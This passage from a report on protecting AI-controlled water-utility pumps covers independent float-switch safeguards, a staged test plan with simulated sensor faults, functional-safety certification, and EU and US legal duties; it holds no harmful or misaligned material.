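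The analysis is hard to check. Mooyaart counts more than 1,200 pages of fault trees, with many inconsistencies between the model and the report. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, Waasdorp (2025) looked for events the analysis may omit and examined three of 58 candidates: gaps in knowledge, parts whose failure rate changes with age, and human repairs whose reliability nobody has verified. Waasdorp concludes that such omissions could raise the estimated chance of non-closure tenfold, or that better information could cut it by up to half.

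The estimated probability of non-closure depends heavily on repairs by operators. Before any credit for repairs, the thesis gives the fault tree's probability of non-closure as 0.7 in one place and 0.07 in another, while its baseline for the whole barrier is 0.01. Even if 0.07 is right, operators have to repair faults in time to save about six out of seven closures that would otherwise fail. The figures for their success come from a general handbook on human error, and drills at the barrier have not confirmed them. With poorly trained operators, Waasdorp's estimate of non-closure rises to 0.09. One expert also described a water pump that failed when it was needed because nobody had tested it after maintenance.

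The analysis also assumes that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the storm, although the barrier has never closed in a storm as severe as the one it was designed for. Waasdorp rightly presents the new numbers as illustrative. Only four experts supplied estimates for the gaps in knowledge. Combining all of these as if they were independent gave a chance above 30 per cent that the barrier would fail to close, a figure Waasdorp warns against taking literally.

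### A combined test for the example tank

Although the rules for the example tank make sense separately, some conflict when a storm, an overdue test and a false reading coincide. Storm mode fills the tank to 4.7 m, but the inspection rule keeps the level below 3.9 m if the last full test of the float switch was 20 months ago. When the gauge reading does not rise as expected from the flow meters, leaving the pump on is sensible only if the float switch works.

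The town has to resolve these conflicts before the test. It could keep the 3.9 m limit during the storm, which gives up 160 cubic metres, or 2 hours and 40 minutes of supply at average demand. When the water balance fails, the PLC would stop the pump for half an hour to check whether the gauge responds. If staff test the float before the storm arrives, the tank can fill to 4.7 m.

The test begins with the level at 2.5 m, the pump running and the town drawing 60 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by half a metre an hour. The water-balance check runs every half hour and responds to a difference of 8 cm.

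| Time | What the testers do | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Send a storm warning | The PLC has the storm settings within 5 minutes, with an upper limit of 3.9 m |
| 1:00 | Make all three gauges read about 3 m and cut the radio link | The control centre gets an alarm within 5 minutes. The pump is off by 1:45, with the true level below 3.5 m |
| 1:45 | Keep the readings at 3 m | By 2:20 the PLC reports a false reading, not a leak, and estimates the level from the flow meters |
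| 7:00 | Cut the pump's power for six hours | The true level is between 3.5 and 4.2 m at the start and never falls below 1.4 m |
| 13:00 | Restore the power, the link and the gauges | The fallback controller restarts the pump within 30 minutes. The AI controller stays out until a person has recorded the cause |

The false readings should fluctuate slightly so that they pass the check for a constant signal. The limit of 1:45 allows for bad timing, where the readings become false just under ten minutes before a check. The difference is still below 8 cm at that check, and the next one comes half an hour later. With five minutes to stop the pump, the total delay is 45 minutes, in which the level rises by 0.38 m.

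The town should run the test first in a simulator, with many starting tank levels and water demands, and then on the real PLC with a simulated tank. In one version, the radio link should stay up so that the AI controller keeps sending commands based on the false readings and the supervisor has to override them.

A harder version of the test also jams the float switch and falsifies the flow meters to match the gauges. The water balance then looks normal, and the tank overflows four hours after the readings become false. The tank passes only if an operator, alerted by the lost link, reads the painted scale and stops the pump within 80 minutes, by which time the level is about 3.7 m. If the storm has blocked the road, the tank fails, and the town needs a second float switch or a rule that staff test the existing one before every storm.

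The town should run the live version of the test in calm weather, with the power cut for one hour. An observer beside the scale should stop the pump by hand if the level reaches 4.5 m. One successful test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure probabilities above 95 per cent, so the main purpose is to find mistakes in the design. After correcting a mistake, the town should repeat the whole sequence, because changing one rule can interfere with another.

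## Certification and legal duties

A town that has tested its fallback may still have to convince a regulator, an insurer or its own council, none of whom watched the tests. It can help to have a certificate, which is a written statement, usually from an independent body, that something meets a stated standard. The certificate's value to the town depends on what that body examined.

### What a certificate covers

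| What the body examined | What the certificate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A device, such as a float switch | How often this model fails dangerously | Whether the installer hung it at the right height |
| A protective function, such as the float, relay and contactor together | The chance that the pump keeps running when the water reaches the float | Whether the town tests the parts as often as the calculation assumes |
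| A development process, such as an AI vendor's | The vendor's care in specifying, reviewing and testing software | Whether this product suits this town |
| A whole plant | The plant's compliance with the chosen criteria on the day | Anything the criteria omit |

Certifying one part of a system does not certify the whole system. In the example tank, the float switch alone has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, but the relay and contactor raise it to 0.015 for the whole function. At Taum Sauk, a certificate for the two contact probes would have been accurate but useless, because the probes were too high. Approval of a whole project can be even less specific. The Blue Dot Network, which published the case study of K-water's Hwaseong plant, judges infrastructure projects on broad criteria of quality and sustainability, so its approval is not evidence of how a chemical doser behaves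 after losing its sensor.

A certificate applies only to the version that the certifying body examined. A PLC program may stay the same for ten years, but a vendor may retrain an AI model every month, and a controller that learns during operation changes continuously. The certifying body would have to either require a frozen model or certify the retraining procedure and limit what retraining may change.

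### Integrity levels and separate protection

IEC 61508 uses one scale of safety integrity levels (SIL) for functions that act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously. The second scale counts dangerous failures per hour, which the table converts to years:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand, if called on rarely | Average time between dangerous failures, if called on often |
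|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The levels also prescribe development methods, because engineers can't measure the rate of design mistakes as they can measure the wear of a relay.

A related standard, IEC 61511, applies these ideas to chemical plants and other process industries, and a water utility can follow it too. It requires the protection to be separate enough from ordinary control that a failure of the control cannot weaken the protection. Otherwise, the utility must build the ordinary control to the same standard as the protection, which is hardly practical for a neural network. If the protection is separate, the AI controller needs no certificate, but the engineers must assume that it will fail dangerously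 at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) on average, however well it has performed so far.

Suppose the town accepts one overflow of the example tank in 500 years. If the AI controller fails dangerously once in 11.4 years, the protection may fail at most

11.4 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.023

of the times it has to act. The float function, at 0.015, is good enough and gives about one overflow in 760 years. For a chlorine overdose that the town would accept only once in 10,000 years, the limit is 0.0011, so the protection has to be SIL 2, and near the strict end of it.

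### Where the separation fails

This calculation multiplies two failure rates, so it is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the town replaces the float with a line in the PLC's program that stops the pump at 4.9 m, and this line uses the same gauge as the AI controller. Once in ten years, the gauge sticks at 3 m. The AI controller then keeps pumping and the PLC doesn't stop the pump, because both use the false low reading. The tank overflows about once in ten years, whereas with a separate float a stuck gauge would cause an overflow about once in 670 years. The protection therefore needs its own sensor. The supervisor has the same weakness if it uses that gauge. Even if the supervisor is fully independent, IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk for it without a certificate.

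An AI controller can also undermine the safety argument by triggering the protection too often. Suppose it saves money by filling the tank to the brim, so the float has to stop the pump twice a week. The float, relay and contactor together fail dangerously 0.03 times a year, and each failure now leads to an overflow within days. The town can expect an overflow every 33 years, 23 times as often as in the earlier calculation, even though the protective function is unchanged and still rates SIL 1 on the scale for frequent use. A utility should therefore make a maximum number of float trips a year a condition of running the AI controller, have the PLC count the trips, and withdraw the controller if they exceed the limit.

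Some harms, such as those from a badly chosen coagulant dose, also lack a simple physical limit. A meter that measures cloudiness after the filters could close the outlet, but the town would then depend on the water stored in its tank, which would last only a few hours.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes using AI inside a safety function, protecting AI-controlled equipment with a safety function that contains no AI, and using AI to help design safety functions. The float switch that protects an AI-controlled pump is the second arrangement. A learned estimator that decides when to stop the pump would be the first, which is much harder to justify. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements for certification.

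ISO and IEC are turning it into a specification, TS 22440, because, according to BSI, existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems. The first part will contain the requirements. DIN, the German standards body, describes that part in its entry *Artificial intelligence* as a companion to the existing safety standards, so it would add to IEC 61508 instead of replacing it. The third part, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

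The car industry is further ahead and has its own document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes certifying AI in cars much as IEC 61511 would allow an AI controller in a waterworks. A verifiable monitor triggers a safe state when the AI fails, and the argument for safety rests on that monitor. This works only if the monitor detects the failure and a safe state exists, and a sewage pump in a storm can't safely stop the way a car usually can.

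It is unclear whether any learned controller in a waterworks holds a functional safety certificate. The public accounts of the K-water and RLCore systems focus on savings and operator control and don't seem to mention one, but a supplier may hold a certificate without advertising it. If a vendor describes its controller as "certified", the utility should ask to see the certificate and check whether it covers the model, the PLC underneath or only the vendor's quality procedures.

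### The guidance of December 2025

The most specific official advice comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia and seven partner agencies, including the NSA, which announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). Overall, the agencies advise operators to add AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the two lead agencies, advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below required safety or performance levels. They give no figures, so each utility must set its own. In the example tank, the supervisor's limits of 4.7 and 1.4 m are safety thresholds, and a demand forecast error of 30 per cent lasting three hours is a performance threshold.

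The guidance also recommends that operators add the new ways an AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety procedures and incident plans. It advises operators to keep the power to switch AI features off and to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. The vendor should also tell its customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A small town will find these terms much easier to obtain before it signs the vendor's contract than after.

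The guidance is firmest on large language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control because they can produce plausible but false information. Tian and colleagues' agents, which run sewer pumps from weather warnings, come close to making such decisions, since pumping at the wrong time can flood homes and the guidance counts property damage as a safety matter. Their design gives final authority to a check on proposed actions and the old water-level rules. But the check may miss cases where the agents should have proposed an action and didn't, so the level rules need to be able to start the pumps by themselves.

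The guidance is less consistent about other kinds of AI. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, yet its examples include small predictive models that run inside PLCs and help maintain a known safe state. On the stricter reading, such a model may raise an alarm or stop the pump early, but the float must still work without the model.

CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure and that current AI standards mostly concern office computing. Their guidance is entirely voluntary, but a court or an insurer might still treat it as a sign of what a careful operator would have done.

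### European law

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that its provider intends as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and narrows the term "safety component". Under one of its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for automation or for optimising performance has no safety function.

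An AI controller that schedules pumps to save electricity will probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, but software that only monitors pipes may be covered. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI pressure sensor as high-risk, along with AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. It excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. IEC 61511 uses similar reasoning, but the Act applies it to the software's purpose, which the provider chooses how to describe.

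A chlorine controller is harder to classify. Disinfection prevents disease, which sounds like a safety function, but a vendor may sell the software as a way to save chemicals. *Risk levels of AI systems*, a page from the Austrian regulator RTR, quotes an older recital that describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". That wording might exclude a doser, since a waterworks can hardly function without one. But the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), reads the amendment as exempting optimisers from high-risk status only if their failure creates no health or safety risk, and a doser's failure clearly can create one. A utility would be wise to treat such a controller as high-risk until somebody settles the question.

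The list does not include storm sewers, dams or flood barriers, so AI controllers for them seem to fall outside this category unless they also serve a listed purpose. The Commission gives the example of software that links water levels to lock management for road traffic. A flood barrier that fails to close can kill more people than a faulty pressure sensor, so the potential for harm does not explain the omission.

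The Commission's interpretation is still provisional. It published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, but there is no formal timetable for adopting them and even the final version will not be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that, under the draft, a system is high-risk only if its operator is a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk in a city but not in a neighbouring village. Most governments had not yet implemented that directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*.

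The draft also counts AI that supervises another safety system as performing a safety function. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a software industry response, objects to the corresponding example in the part on regulated products, arguing that the failure of a supervising system does not directly endanger anyone. This is true of software that only reports on the float switch, but not of software that can disable the switch or cancel its alarm. The test should therefore be what the supervising system can change.

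The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. McCann FitzGerald says that systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Whether the Act covers a water utility's existing controller could therefore depend on whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change.

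Once the duties apply, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Under Article 15, backup or fail-safe plans are among the ways to make the system robust. For water supply, the provider assesses its own compliance, so a high-risk label does not lead to an independent certificate.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on network security, applies whether or not the software is a safety component. It generally covers drinking-water and wastewater companies with at least 50 staff or more than 10 million euros in turnover. These companies must manage risks to their systems, including those from suppliers, and keep backups and plans for maintaining service in a crisis. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. An attack on an AI pump scheduler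 could trigger these duties even if the AI Act does not cover the scheduler. White & Case reported in July 2026 that amendments to NIS2 were still under negotiation.

### American law

The United States has no comparable law on AI in waterworks, but existing limits still apply. A utility that adds too much chlorine breaks the same rule whether software or an operator set the dose.

The main federal law on preparing for failures and attacks is America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. It requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks from natural hazards and malicious acts, including risks to their automated systems, and to write an emergency plan. They must review both every five years and certify to EPA that they have done so, but EPA does not test whether the plan would work. The most recent assessment deadline for the smallest of these systems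 was 30 June 2026, four weeks before the attacks on American water systems began.

Braham, with about 1,700 residents, falls below the threshold. According to Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, so do some 45,000 other systems, compared with about 5,000 medium-sized and large ones. The exemption spares small towns costly work, but they are also the least likely to have an engineer who would do it without being required to.

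EPA has little power to require more. In 2023 it issued a memo interpreting existing rules as covering cybersecurity, but withdrew it after legal challenges and opposition from the water sector. It can still act against critical flaws in an emergency.

On 10 August 2026, two Democratic senators introduced a bill to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities, which Republicans and the industry have long opposed (Willson, 2026, *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). The bill, the Water Cyber Shield Act, would also give EPA money and tools for assessments (TechRadar, *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*). Local leaders pressed Congress to act, but St. George (2026), in *Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms, but Congress faces hurdles*, expected difficulties. The bill had not become law by early October, and if it does not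 pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Kramer and colleagues put the proposed budget at $600 million a year, with stricter standards for some systems than for others. Split evenly among 50,000 systems, that is $12,000 each, which would pay for a few float switches and a yearly inspection but not another operator. They also describe a Texas pilot in which security companies look for weaknesses at no cost to the utilities. Both measures are aimed at intruders, so neither would necessarily have led anyone to replace the worn-out batteries at Richmond.

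### Safety cases and checklists

A checklist records whether a utility has taken certain measures, such as fitting a high-level float to the example tank's pump. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the tank, it has to show that the float stops the pump before the tank overflows, whatever the AI controller commands, and state the conditions under which this holds.

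The difference would have mattered at Taum Sauk, where staff ticked inspection sheets. An argument that the probes protected the wall would have needed evidence that water reached the probes before it reached the lowest panel, and a survey would have shown that it didn't. At Richmond, a single checklist item requiring a battery test every six months might have been enough to prevent the basement from flooding.

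Safety cases can fail too. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, the official inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Few people on a town council could find a weak assumption in a long safety case, whereas a checklist is easy to inspect. It is better to derive the checklist from the safety case, so that each yearly item tests an assumption the safety case depends on. If an item fails, the AI controller loses its permission to run until someone repairs the fault.

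### A shared design for small utilities

A town of 1,700 people can't afford to write a safety case from scratch. Roxey, in *Read the Gauge, Not the Screen*, proposes that experts write a "design basis" once for a whole class of waterworks, as the nuclear industry does for reactors, and that small utilities adopt the parts that apply to them. It would first state what must never happen, then show what prevents it regardless of who attacks. The argument could not rely on anything an intruder can compromise, such as the accuracy of the readings on a screen, and two protections would count as separate only if no single event could defeat both.

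Roxey applies the same test to human oversight of AI. A person who supervises an AI controller adds protection only if they have information from a source other than the AI, which in the example tank is the painted scale. This test is stricter than the usual "human in the loop" requirement, which an operator watching only the AI's own display would satisfy.

Roxey's short version has six steps, such as practising manual operation and listing every controller and modem that its maker no longer supports, with a date for replacing it. According to Roxey, all six now appear in federal guidance too. These steps are useful, but they are themselves a checklist. The full argument takes more work, because waterworks differ from each other more than reactors of one model do. Tank size, pump output and peak demand all change the safe thresholds. A town could probably not adopt a design in an afternoon,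 as Roxey hopes, but it could fill in a template like this one:

| Shared claim | Local entry for the example tank | Evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump stops before the tank overflows, without software | Float at 4.9 m, overflow at 5 m, pump at 160 cubic metres an hour | A yearly test in which the water lifts the float | Test overdue, or a stronger pump |
| The pump restarts before the tank runs low, without software | Float at 1.4 m, demand up to 120 cubic metres an hour, restart within 30 minutes | Timed restarts and meter records | Higher demand, a large fire or a power cut |
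| Staff can find the true level without the screen | Painted scale, reached and read within 80 minutes | A timed drill at night | Road closed, or no trained operator available |

A shared design also creates the risk that an intruder who understands one plant understands them all. The towns should therefore share the claims, calculations and tests, but not passwords or a remote connection.

Sharing the PLC program itself could help towns detect tampering. According to Roxey, the one organisation known to have discovered altered PLC logic noticed that the programs at several of its own sites no longer matched. A town with a single plant has no second copy to compare, but if twenty towns ran the same fallback program, with only the local settings different, each could check its copy against the others.
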